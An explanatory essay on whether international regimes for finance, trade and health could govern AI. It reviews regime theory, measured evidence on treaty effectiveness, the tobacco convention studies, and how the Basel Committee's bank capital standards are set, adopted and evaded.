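# Whether international regimes for finance, trade and health can govern a single advanced technology

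## The question and the three regimes

An international regime is the set of rules, bodies and routines through which states cooperate in one area, such as bank safety or epidemics. The regimes for finance, trade and health are decades old, and many people now want to use them, or copies of them, to govern a single technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI). Gene technology raised the same problem half a century ago.

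The case for international rules is that a technology's harms can cross borders. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies on international bodies, describes an AI system that is built in one country and misused by someone in a second, harming a third, or several at once if the misuse is a cyberattack. Genetically modified seed can also cross a border in a sack of grain. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) lists those guidelines among the more successful examples of nonbinding rules. But scientists wrote them for laboratories, and the modified crops that followed came under trade, health and biodiversity rules all at once.

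By 2023, Maas and Villalobos had counted 49 proposals for new international AI institutions. Finance is a recurring model. Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering, argues in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026) that AI should be compared to finance, not nuclear arms control. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Foreign Affairs essay in Greek translation, wants an AI standards body like those for finance, aviation and shipping. Other proposals draw on health. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) borrows from international epidemic rules a short list of events that trigger an alarm before harm is confirmed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) follows types of AI incident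 through six phases, much as epidemiologists follow an infection. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws on trade, treating a 1995 agreement on technical standards as a foundation for compatible AI rules.

### What a regime is, and what binds its members

The usual academic definition, from Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), is more exact. It describes regimes as "sets of implicit or explicit principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures" on which states' expectations converge in a given area. The four parts run from the general to the particular. In trade, a principle might be that open markets make countries richer, and a norm might be that a country should treat its trading partners alike. A rule might cap the tariff on a certain good, and a procedure might set out how members vote or hear complaints. Krasner treats new rules under existing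 norms as a change within a regime, and new norms as the start of a new regime.

Transfer means using a device from one regime to govern something else. The devices people want to transfer are mostly rules and procedures, such as blacklists. Governments put up with a blacklist in finance because they share the conviction that dirty money hurts everybody. The blacklist is easy to copy without that conviction.

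A regime is also more than an agreement. If Washington and Beijing agreed to halt some kind of training run for ninety days, they would have the beginnings of a regime only if each kept to some general obligation even when doing so was no longer in its interest.

Scholars disagree about whether regimes have any effect. In Krasner's own volume, Susan Strange argued that they collapse as soon as power or interests shift. Most of the other contributors took the middle view that regimes can matter where states, each acting alone, reach a result they all dislike. The textbook case is the prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cheat than if neither does. On this view, regimes cannot help where each state cares only about its lead over the other, because one side's gain is then the other's loss.

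*Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* (Lee, 2026) calls the American–Chinese AI race a prisoners' dilemma because both countries would gain from safeguards but neither trusts the other to slow down. If that is right, a regime could help. But Lee also writes that a country that falls behind could lose global primacy, and a contest over primacy looks much more like the case in which regimes are useless.

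Regimes also differ in how they bind states. The trade regime rests on treaties, which oblige the states that join them. The International Health Regulations are also binding but, unusually, take effect automatically for every state that does not object or enter a reservation by a deadline. Much of the financial regime rests instead on soft law, meaning agreed standards that are not legally binding and that states choose to put into their own law. The Basel Committee (2018), the club of central banks and supervisors that writes the world's bank-safety standards, states in its charter that its decisions "do not have legal force". It relies entirely on its members' promise to write the standards into domestic law by an agreed date. Even so, countries outside the Committee widely adopt its standards, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance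 of Banking*.

Governments can adopt soft law quickly. The leaders of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, created FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, and Trager notes that the new body adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of 11 September 2001. Governments can also drop soft law quickly. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former official of the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, recalls the 2021 deal on a 15 per cent minimum tax for companies, which unravelled when President Trump took the United States out of it. States can leave treaties too, but many treaties require them to give notice first.

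### The bodies

Three bodies matter most in finance. The Basel Committee's best-known standards set how much capital (owners' money that can absorb losses) a bank must hold. The committee decides by consensus, and its members undergo peer review, in which officials from other countries assess their laws and practice.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) monitors the financial system as a whole and coordinates the national authorities and standard-setters responsible for its parts. It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and reaches about 70 more through six regional groups (FSB, 2026).

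FATF sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It assesses whether governments regulate their banks properly, but does not inspect the banks itself. It publicly names countries that fall short, placing them on a grey list for increased monitoring or, in the worst cases, a blacklist. Trager counts 40 members, up from 16 at the start, and some 200 jurisdictions committed to its standards.

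Trade has one central body, the World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, which administers a family of treaties. One of these, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, bars governments from using product rules as needless obstacles to imports. A member that accuses another of breaking the rules can take its complaint to dispute settlement, where a panel rules on it.

The main body in health is the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. Its members rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and have amended them since, most recently in 2024. According to the CDC, the American public health agency, a government that spots a worrying event has 48 hours to assess it and, if it qualifies, 24 hours to report it. The WHO then decides, with advice from outside experts, whether the event is a public health emergency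 of international concern. If it is, the WHO recommends measures to member states.

The WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization jointly run the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards on matters such as additives, pesticide residues and labels. The standards are voluntary, but under the WTO's agreement on food safety, a government with stricter import rules may have to justify them scientifically. This gives Codex more weight than its legal status suggests.

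### Three things the question can mean

People who say that finance, trade or health bodies could "govern AI" may mean any of three different things, and a fair amount of disagreement comes from confusing them.

The most modest approach is governing by use. Each existing body deals with the technology in its own field, so bank supervisors handle AI in banks and health agencies handle AI in hospitals. Some of this is under way. The FSB (2026) drafted sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI and took comments on them until 22 July. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the search for a single global AI institution had faded in under a year, and that many people expected overlapping institutions for particular uses and impacts. Scholars call this a regime complex, meaning that several regimes cover one subject and none is in charge of the others.

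Governing a technology by its uses leaves a gap in the oversight of its development. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, complains that the UN's work on AI is all on the "demand side", and that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. A bank supervisor may be able to stop a bank from using a model, but has no say in how the laboratory trained it.

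A second meaning is that states copy the design of an existing body to create a new one for AI. The new body might, for example, use FATF's assessments and lists for AI safety instead of money laundering. Trager and Wagman both propose versions of this. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports a similar American plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wants a US-led standards body modeled on a US financial regulator.

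Copying has its doubters. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), many scholars think it wrong to replicate any single institution, and several would rather combine functions from a number of them. Microsoft came to a similar view after talking to experts on six institutions: it decided to ask which functions AI governance needs and to stop asking which institution AI governance should resemble. (Microsoft is, it should be said, a company that such a body would regulate.)

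Rules can also be enforced by leverage, where trade or finance supplies the penalty for breaking rules made elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr in which countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU states, would make access to their markets depend on testing before release and on independent audits. The rules might one day come from the kind of UN institution that 22 political leaders asked governments to explore in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain and France as missing from the signatories. Leverage is appealing in such cases because it does not require the signature of the country it targets.

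Trager's plan combines copying with leverage, because members could refuse to trade in AI products and chips with states that fail the standard. The distinction is still useful because the evidence for each differs. Bank regulators' record on AI inside banks doesn't show whether a blacklist would work on AI developers, and a blacklist that works on small economies may have no effect on a large one that controls the chips.

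### Rules issued, rules followed, results

Claims that a regime "works" are similarly ambiguous, because they can refer to its output, compliance with it or its effectiveness. Suppose a town lowers the speed limit on one street from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. Output is the rules issued, in this case the new limit and the signs. Compliance is whether people follow the rules, which the town can measure by counting cars travelling under 30. Effectiveness is how much the rules change outcomes compared with what would have happened without them, here measured by injuries avoided.

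A rule can be obeyed without having any effect, and it can have an effect even when many people break it. If a street is so narrow that everyone already drove at 25, a sign setting the limit at 25 gets perfect compliance but changes nothing. If half the drivers ignore the limit but still slow from 55 to 40, compliance is poor but fewer children get hurt. Effectiveness is much harder to measure than compliance, because nobody can observe the same street in the same year without the sign. A researcher has to compare the street with similar ones or with its own past, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as a bakery closing and halving the traffic.

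States are even harder to study than streets. Levy, Young and Zürn surveyed research on regimes for a project that asked what happens to environmental agreements after they are signed and how implementation influences their effectiveness. Later syntheses of treaty studies have tried to quantify the answer.

Advocates of transfer often cite one measure as evidence of another. Trager calls FATF particularly effective at changing how states behave, and cites its growth in membership and the 200 or so jurisdictions committed to its standards. Those figures measure commitments and do not show how much less money criminals launder. Wagman's verdict, that the system is far from perfect but changed behaviour at scale, comes from someone who helped to build it. Trager also argues that states' adoption of AI standards would be easy to verify because laws are public, so nobody needs to send inspectors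 to California to learn whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents. Public laws do show what a state has adopted, but finding out whether companies obey them, and whether anyone is safer, would take other evidence.

### Activities and technologies

States organised these regimes by activity because the problems they wanted to fix arose from particular activities: a bank collapsed and hurt lenders abroad, a tariff provoked another tariff, a ship brought in a disease. A ministry or central bank already handled each problem and sent its own people. Under the Basel Committee's charter, the members are central banks and authorities that supervise banks directly, and their delegates should be senior enough to commit their institutions. Soft law can work there because the people who agree to a standard can apply it to the banks they oversee, but none of them can commit anybody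 to a way of training an AI model.

Most governments have no equivalent office for AI. Lee argues that AI "does not remain confined to one industry" and runs through the economy, science and defence. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) warns that failures in AI components could cascade across energy, transport, finance and communications. One frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can sort loan applications in a bank, summarise patients' notes in a hospital and be sold as an online service in dozens of countries. Bank supervisors would look at the loans, health regulators at the notes and trade officials at the sale. A flaw in the model itself would affect all three, but none of these officials would be responsible for it.

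States have sometimes created an international body for a particular technology, as they did in 1957 with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff work inside the facilities that handle nuclear material. Accascina wants something comparable for AI laboratories. Wagman thinks the comparison fails because nuclear weapons programmes belonged to states and had identifiable sites, whereas private firms build AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world.

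States may be able to govern a technology even if it spreads across every industry. Money is used in every industry too, and states still found a way to police some of its movements, largely because large sums tend to pass through banks, which can lose their licences. Trager hopes that companies that supply computing power could play a similar role for AI by handing over data on the frontier models that run on their machines.

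## Do international agreements change what states do? The measured record

More than 250,000 international treaties exist, and researchers have measured the effects of very few. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered the measurements they could find. The one exception they found was treaties on trade and finance, which fairly consistently did what their drafters wanted.

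That exception is encouraging for anyone who hopes to govern AI with mechanisms from trade or finance. The strength of that evidence depends on how the team arrived at it.

### Fifty-three treaties on one scale

The project took ten years and borrowed its methods from medicine, where researchers routinely look for every trial of a drug and combine the results. The team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and kept 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. They excluded treaties between only two countries. They pooled the results of 82 of the 224 studies, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

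The paper describes these 82 as the higher-quality studies. Mathieu Poirier, who worked on the project, says in a Nautilus interview, *Do International Treaties Work?*, that they were the ones that reported their results in enough detail to combine. These descriptions differ, because a careless study can still report its results in detail.

The studies are awkward to combine because they measure different things, which might be tonnes of a pollutant, numbers of child workers or dollars of imports. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), a plan published in advance, proposed dividing the difference between countries with and without a treaty by the standard deviation, which measures how much countries ordinarily vary. If treaty members recycle 34 per cent of their waste, other countries recycle 30 per cent and the standard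 deviation is 20 percentage points, the effect is 4/20, or 0.2. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that the team settled on Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is ordinarily an estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, so it depends on the precision of the estimate as well as the size of the effect. Suppose one treaty raises trade by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, and another cuts deaths in civil wars by 30 per cent, with a standard error of 20. The first gets a Z of 5 and the second gets 1.5, which is below the usual threshold of about 2. Most people would prefer the second treaty, but it scores much lower. Trade economists can often use records for thousands of pairs of countries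 over decades, which by itself raises their Z-statistics.

The team sorted the treaties into six policy areas: environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. In the first five, they could not distinguish the pooled effect from zero, and some individual results were the opposite of what the treaties intended. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Studies linked it to lower human rights ratings from Amnesty International and more child labour, and found no gain in health. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, was linked to less child labour.

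Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties in the five weak areas may have been "insufficiently studied", which does not mean they failed. The main paper's title omits this caveat.

The review covers treaties, but the Basel Committee's bank standards and FATF's recommendations are soft law. The good average for "trade and finance treaties" is therefore not evidence that the standards or the recommendations work.

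### Which designs did better

Outside trade and finance, the team compared treaties on four features: enforcement, complaint procedures, oversight of members, and transparency. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement here means a specific penalty that a court, committee or other authority can impose, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

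Retaliation may help explain that last result. A country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, whatever the treaty provides, but its neighbours have no similar way to respond if it jails its journalists.

The result on the other three features is discouraging for people who want to copy mechanisms from one regime to another, because peer review is a form of oversight and reporting AI incidents is a form of transparency. Trager's proposed AI standards body looks better on this evidence, since its members could refuse to trade chips with a country that fails the standard, assuming they would do so.

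But the finding is a correlation, and states don't add penalty clauses at random. They may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case the clause is a sign of good intentions and does little by itself. If drafters instead add penalties where they expect cheating, the true benefit is larger than it appears. The data are too limited to settle this, because excluding trade and finance from the 53 treaties leaves very few for any combination of area and feature. Poirier and Hoffman nevertheless advise that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, which is strong advice to base on a correlation.

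Smaller negotiations also did better. Poirier puts the favourable range at fewer than about five countries. One explanation, from the policymakers' summary, is that a text gets weaker as more countries have to agree to it. Poirier also suggests that small groups may already be like-minded. The first explanation implies that a handful of states should draft the rules for AI and invite others later. But if small groups do well because their members already agree, keeping a meeting small would not help states that disagree, such as the United States and China. The WTO does not fit easily with either explanation, because it has more than 160 members and is among the forums whose treaties did show effects.

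Researchers found the largest treaty effects when they measured from the moment of signing. In *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders), Hoffman reports much smaller effects at ratification, when a state formally agrees to be bound, and none when the treaty comes into force. The research team concludes that the negotiation itself produces much of the effect, as officials meet, journalists pay attention, campaigners apply pressure, and governments change their habits before any law requires it.

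Another explanation is that states change policy early to help get an agreement ratified. *Before ratification*, a study of trade agreements between rich and developing countries, shows that developing countries adopted car emission standards after signing but before ratification. The proposed reason is that they wanted to win over groups in the richer country whose support the agreement needed. If so, ratification matters a great deal. A third possibility is that governments sign after they have already decided to change course, in which case the treaty may have had no effect.

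### Who signs

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance may show only that states sign treaties that require little of them.

Suppose 50 of 100 states would ban a chemical even without a treaty, and exactly those 50 sign a treaty banning it. Compliance is 100 per cent, and signing correlates perfectly with having a ban, since all 50 signatories have one and none of the other states do. But the treaty has had no effect, because the signatories would have banned the chemical anyway.

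Suppose 60 states sign a treaty banning a chemical, and 50 of them would have banned it anyway. Of the other ten, four ban it because of the treaty and six do nothing. Compliance is 54 out of 60, or 90 per cent, which may make the treaty look weak, but it has changed what four states do. If only the first 50 had signed, compliance would have been perfect and the treaty would have changed nothing.

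Hoffman and Røttingen (2013), in *Dark sides of the proposed Framework Convention on Global Health’s many virtues*, argued that states would agree to the convention, which health lawyers wanted, "exactly when it is probably no longer needed". They added that powerful states often base treaty terms on standards they already meet.

Researchers can reduce this problem with quasi-experiments, which use statistics to estimate what would have happened without the treaty, but they rarely have. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, cite a search of all the quantitative evaluations of international law that found only one quasi-experiment, on how tax treaties between pairs of countries affect foreign investment. Pooling studies doesn't solve the problem either. If each study's estimate includes things a treaty's members would have done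 anyway, the average of 82 studies has the same bias, with a narrower margin of error.

The error probably runs in different directions in different areas. In trade, it should make treaties look more effective than they are, because governments on good terms sign agreements with each other and would likely have traded more regardless. Broner, Martin and colleagues compiled a database of 77,000 agreements signed between 1800 and 2020 and use treaties as a proxy for how closely states are aligned. Signing tends to come before growth in trade between the two countries, which is what one would see whether treaties caused the trade or good relations caused both.

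In human rights, the error may run the other way. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for a breach. A treaty that attracts such governments can look harmful even if it has no effect. Almost every state has joined the child-rights convention, so there are hardly any non-members to compare with the members.

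So the gap between trade and the rest is probably smaller than it looks, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Whether trade is just easier to measure

Customs officers have counted imports for centuries because governments tax them. A tariff treaty is meant to change that quantity, and it does so in few steps: the duty falls, the price falls, and importers buy more. A human rights treaty has to change what a parliament, a police force and prisons do before it helps anybody, and no office counts the wars that a security treaty prevented. These differences must explain some of the gap in measured effects between the areas.

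Even in trade, however, good data don't always show that agreements have a large overall effect. *Big treaties, small effects* uses tariff and import records for each product line to examine 27 agreements that the United States made with individual countries under a 1934 law. The agreements did not raise total American imports from the partner countries, but they caused a large rise in imports of specific goods. Researchers have only the totals for most trade agreements, and on totals alone these 27 would have looked like failures. The article makes a similar claim about total trade under the WTO and its predecessor, although more recent estimates of the WTO's effect are clearly positive.

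The result of evaluating an AI agreement can depend on how detailed the records were before the agreement began.

### The missing area: health

Health was not one of the six areas, although the project began as a review of international law's effects on health. States have written few treaties specifically about health, so the plan also covered wider conditions that affect it, such as war, poverty and trade.

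Two members of the team had already covered 90 evaluations in a review published in 2015, though it was not based on a systematic search, as Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge in their plan for the larger review. The 2015 review found much the same split, with treaties succeeding in economic matters and failing at social progress. The two reviewers thought health treaties could borrow three things from economic ones: incentives for people with the power to act, institutions that put the rules into effect, and interest groups that push for them.

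The best test in health is the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which was adopted in 2003 and had 181 parties by 2019. It is also the closest example in this literature to a treaty about a single technology. Tobacco is where a health treaty should be most likely to work, because the product is well defined and deadly, and governments know that taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free workplaces reduce its use.

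For the 2019 study, Hoffman and colleagues collected data on yearly cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which account for more than 95 per cent of the world's consumption. Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not have separated the treaty's effect from the existing decline. They therefore tested whether the decline sped up after 2003. In one method, they extended the earlier trend and looked for a break in it. In the other, they used pre-2003 relationships to predict each country's consumption from its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development, then compared the predictions with actual consumption.

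Neither method showed that the global decline in smoking had accelerated. By 2008 the average adult was smoking about 150 cigarettes a year more than forecast, but the forecast was imprecise, and a gap smaller than 364 would not have been statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level. Even if the treaty had cut smoking by 200 cigarettes per adult a year, the effect could therefore have gone undetected. Moving the starting date to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the treaty became binding in each country did not change the result.

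The global average hid opposite results in richer and poorer countries. Ten years after the treaty, adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while adults in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Some of this may have little to do with the treaty. The European Union demanded strict tobacco rules from countries that wanted to join, and rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries. A more troubling possible explanation, raised in the study, is that tobacco companies moved their marketing from countries with strict rules to countries with weak ones. This would be regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to wherever the rules are laxest. If it happened, the treaty may have hurt people in the countries least able to protect them.

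A reply in the same journal, *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users* (2019), accepted the study's overall conclusions but criticized it for not stressing the long-term value of treaties. The study had conceded that ten years might be too short.

A different team reached a different result in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024), which compared smoking trends before and after each country ratified, in 170 countries excluding China. They counted smokers, whereas the 2019 study had counted cigarettes, and concentrated on people under 25, the age at which most smokers start. Ten years after ratification there were 24 million fewer young smokers than the pre-ratification trends implied, a reduction of 15.5 per cent. They also estimated that 2 million more people aged 45 to 59 had quit.

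The estimate of 24 million has a range of 0.4 to 47.6 million, so the low end is close to zero. The pattern by income is nearly the reverse of the earlier one. Relative to its previous trend, smoking among young people fell most in low-income countries, while its decline slowed in high-income countries. Both results could be true, since rising incomes might let existing smokers buy more cigarettes while fewer teenagers start smoking. The difference could also come from the different starting dates and statistical models. Leaving out China probably explains less of the disagreement, because the 2019 results held up without it.

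Taxes seem to have mattered a lot. In the 23 countries that raised the tax share of the best-selling brand's price by at least 10 percentage points around the time they ratified, the yearly change in youth smoking improved by 2.1 per cent on the old trend, compared with 0.7 per cent in countries that raised it less or not at all. The selection problem applies here too, because a government that ratifies a tobacco treaty and raises tobacco taxes at about the same time has evidently decided to reduce smoking, and might have raised the taxes without the treaty.

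Even supporters of the convention accept that states could have acted on tobacco without it. McHardy (2021), in *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, writes that states could pass most tobacco control measures without a treaty. McInerney (2018), in *The WHO FCTC and global governance*, thinks tobacco control would probably have been a priority regardless, though the convention's legal status gave it extra influence. An expert group that visited countries for *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* credited the convention with a "major contribution" to tobacco policy, especially in poorer countries where controls had been weak.

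McHardy's better argument is that the convention helps governments in court. Tobacco companies sue governments, and the threat of a lawsuit can deter a small country from regulating tobacco. The convention helped Uruguay greatly when it had to defend its tobacco rules against an investment claim. This benefit may take years to show up in cigarette sales, if it ever does, but a country that expects a large foreign company to sue it would still value the help.

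In 2010 the WHO's members adopted a code, without legal force, to discourage rich countries from actively recruiting doctors and nurses from countries with severe shortages. Four years later, Tam, Edge and Hoffman (2016), in *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*, surveyed people who worked on recruitment in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Respondents reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code. An earlier survey, 11 months after the code's adoption, had found the same.

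This evidence is thin, because only 44 of the 393 people on the survey's list replied, and the survey recorded their impressions without tracking nurses. The WHO's own monitoring is consistent with the survey, however. In 2012, 37 of 193 member states said they had taken steps to implement the code, and even that figure is self-reported. The number of doctors trained in sub-Saharan Africa who worked in the United States was still growing by 5.4 per cent a year in 2013.

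Respondents blamed the code's voluntary status, domestic needs and the existence of earlier codes. Tam and colleagues add that the code offered no incentives and had no institutions to carry it out. The governments that adopted it also shared control of hiring with private agencies and regional authorities, and a hospital with unfilled shifts has a strong reason to hire the nurse who applies.

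## Bank rules made by networks of regulators: the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

Neither the WHO's recruitment code nor the Basel Committee's standards for bank capital have legal force, yet large banks almost everywhere calculate their capital by the Committee's method. The bank standards are followed more widely largely because the officials who agree on them also supervise the banks that must follow them.

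### One rule, from a meeting room to a bank

A bank lends out mostly other people's money, such as deposits. Its owners tend to want little capital, meaning their own money, because the same profit is then a higher return on what they put in. A country that makes its banks hold more capital therefore puts them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, so regulators find it easier to be strict when they act together.

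The Committee's central rule sets minimum capital as a share of the bank's assets, with each type of asset weighted for risk. Take a bank with $60bn of mortgages and $40bn of corporate loans. In the Committee's 2004 accord, Basel II, an ordinary mortgage counts for 35 per cent of its value and a loan to a company with no credit rating counts for 100 per cent:

- Mortgages: $60bn × 35% = $21bn
- Corporate loans: $40bn × 100% = $40bn
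- Weighted assets: $21bn + $40bn = $61bn
- Minimum capital: $61bn × 8% = $4.88bn

A supervisor in Tokyo can compare this bank's 8 per cent ratio with that of a bank in Toronto without reading either bank's loan files. In its guidance, the Bank of England lists comparability "between firms and jurisdictions" among the purposes of the rules British banks must follow from 2027.

The Committee publishes a draft standard, takes comments and settles the final text by consensus. It refers major decisions to an oversight group of central bank governors and heads of supervision, according to *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), a press release from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee. Banks do not have to follow the standard at this stage.

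National authorities then write the standard into their own rules. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies propose a rule, take public comments and vote. In the European Union, the Parliament and the Council pass a regulation, which may leave the Commission some room to adjust it. In Britain, HM Treasury amends the legislation and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, writes the detailed rules. A bank that falls below the minimum is penalised only by its domestic supervisor, which can stop it paying dividends or eventually close it.

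National versions of the rules differ, and banks' capital ratios are comparable only if the rules behind them match. Current American rules weight ordinary first mortgages at a flat 50 per cent, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, a legal briefing on the latest proposals. At that weight the bank above has $70bn of weighted assets and needs $5.6bn of capital. Its $4.88bn is just under 7 per cent of weighted assets, so it fails under the American weights although it passes under the Basel II ones.

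Members of the Basel Committee have checked one another's rules since 2012 through its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. Teams of officials from other members compare a country's rules with the Committee's standard, clause by clause, and publish a grade on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". In December 2014 the United States got the second-best grade, "largely compliant", and the EU got the third, "materially non-compliant". One reason for the EU's grade was that it let banks hold no capital against one type of risk on derivatives they had sold to ordinary companies.

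Although the programme has no penalties, countries under assessment have often corrected smaller deviations before receiving their grades. But the EU chose to keep its derivatives exemption when it rewrote its capital rules a decade later. The grades seem to work best on differences that governments don't care much about.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) also reviews its members, but does not grade them. A country review examines one member in depth, and a thematic review examines one subject, such as bankers' pay, across all of them. The FSB publishes recommendations after both. In a February 2024 review, it advised Switzerland to give its bank supervisor more resources and stronger powers to intervene early. The advice was sound, but it came eleven months after the collapse of Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank.

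### Three accords and a crisis

The first accord, in 1988, owed a good deal to market power. The United States and Britain had announced a joint capital standard in January 1987, and banks elsewhere had reason to fear losing access to New York and London if their regulators stayed out. Japan, whose banks held little capital, joined. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American politicians mainly wanted to remove the Japanese banks' advantage.

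The average capital ratio at major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996, according to a Basel Committee working paper that Patricia Jackson and colleagues published in 1999. They could not establish how much of the rise the accord had caused.

Banks also learned to work around the risk weights. Under the American rules of the early 2000s, a bank that held $100bn of home loans needed $4bn of capital, because mortgages carried a weight of 50 per cent. If it swapped them for top-rated securities made out of such loans, the weight fell to 20 per cent and it needed $1.6bn, though it was still exposed to a fall in American house prices.

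Basel II, agreed in 2004, made the risk weights more detailed and let the largest banks calculate many of them with their own models, subject to their supervisor's permission. It was only just taking effect when the crisis began, so it cannot be entirely to blame. But the investment bank Lehman Brothers already used Basel II's method, and on 10 September 2008 it reported a main capital ratio of about 11 per cent, against a minimum of 4. Lehman filed for bankruptcy five days later. Regulators everywhere could compare its ratio with other banks' ratios, but they learned nothing useful from doing so.

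The definition of capital was also too generous. Of the 8 per cent, only about 2 had to be common shares, which absorb losses most reliably. For the bank in the example, that is $1.22bn out of $4.88bn. Basel III, agreed in 2010, raised the minimum for common shares to 4.5 per cent plus a buffer of 2.5, or $4.27bn for the same bank. It also added a minimum capital requirement of 3 per cent of total assets regardless of risk weights (here $3bn), requirements to hold cash and assets that are easy to sell, and extra capital for the largest banks.

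On the Basel Committee's own figures, large international banks' common equity rose from about 7 per cent of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13 per cent a decade later. In its 2022 evaluation, the Committee judged that banks had become more resilient and found little sign that the reforms had made loans scarcer or more expensive overall. The FSB's 2021 evaluation covered the "too big to fail" reforms, which are meant to let giant banks fail without a public rescue. The FSB reported that these banks' main capital ratios had roughly doubled since 2011, to about 14 per cent, but that obstacles to winding up a failing bank remained.

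The bodies that wrote the standards also carried out these evaluations, and a higher capital ratio does not necessarily mean fewer bank failures. Investors who lost money in 2008 would probably have demanded more capital even without Basel III. The 2022 evaluation found larger gains at the banks the reforms affected most, which is some evidence that the rules mattered, though the weakest banks also had the most reason to raise capital without them. Banks came through the pandemic well, but governments were paying wages and guaranteeing loans at the time.

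Credit Suisse was an awkward test for both sets of reforms. At the end of 2022 it reported a common equity ratio of 14.1 per cent, twice the general Basel minimum including the buffer. Less than three months later, depositors and clients had withdrawn so much money that it could not continue on its own. Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it up, but instead arranged its sale to its rival UBS, with public guarantees.

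Banks keep finding ways to improve their reported numbers. In October 2026 the Committee finished new rules against "window dressing", in which a big bank shrinks for a few days around its reporting date to look less important to the financial system than it is. The rules, announced in BIS's *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026), came some fifteen years after the Committee began scoring banks on their importance to the system.

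### Adoption in late 2026

The last parts of Basel III date from 2017 and 2019 and were due to take effect in January 2023. In March 2026 the oversight group said that about 75 per cent of member jurisdictions had implemented the standards or were about to. The rest had communicated their plans.

The EU has applied all the final Basel III rules since January 2025 except those on trading, which set capital for the bonds, shares and derivatives that banks buy and sell. It postponed the trading rules twice, the second time because other jurisdictions "were failing to make progress", according to a Council of the EU document. With no more postponements available, the Commission adopted a multiplier in June 2026 that offsets the rules' effect on capital for three years from January 2027, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments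 to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes the multiplier as consistent with the Commission's commitment to the Basel standards. The EU will have formally adopted the trading rules, but they will require little or no extra capital from its banks. Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that permanent changes would follow.

Britain will apply most of the package from January 2027. It has delayed until January 2028 the part that lets banks use their own models for trading risks, because the timing in other countries is uncertain (Regulation Tomorrow, *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach*, 2026).

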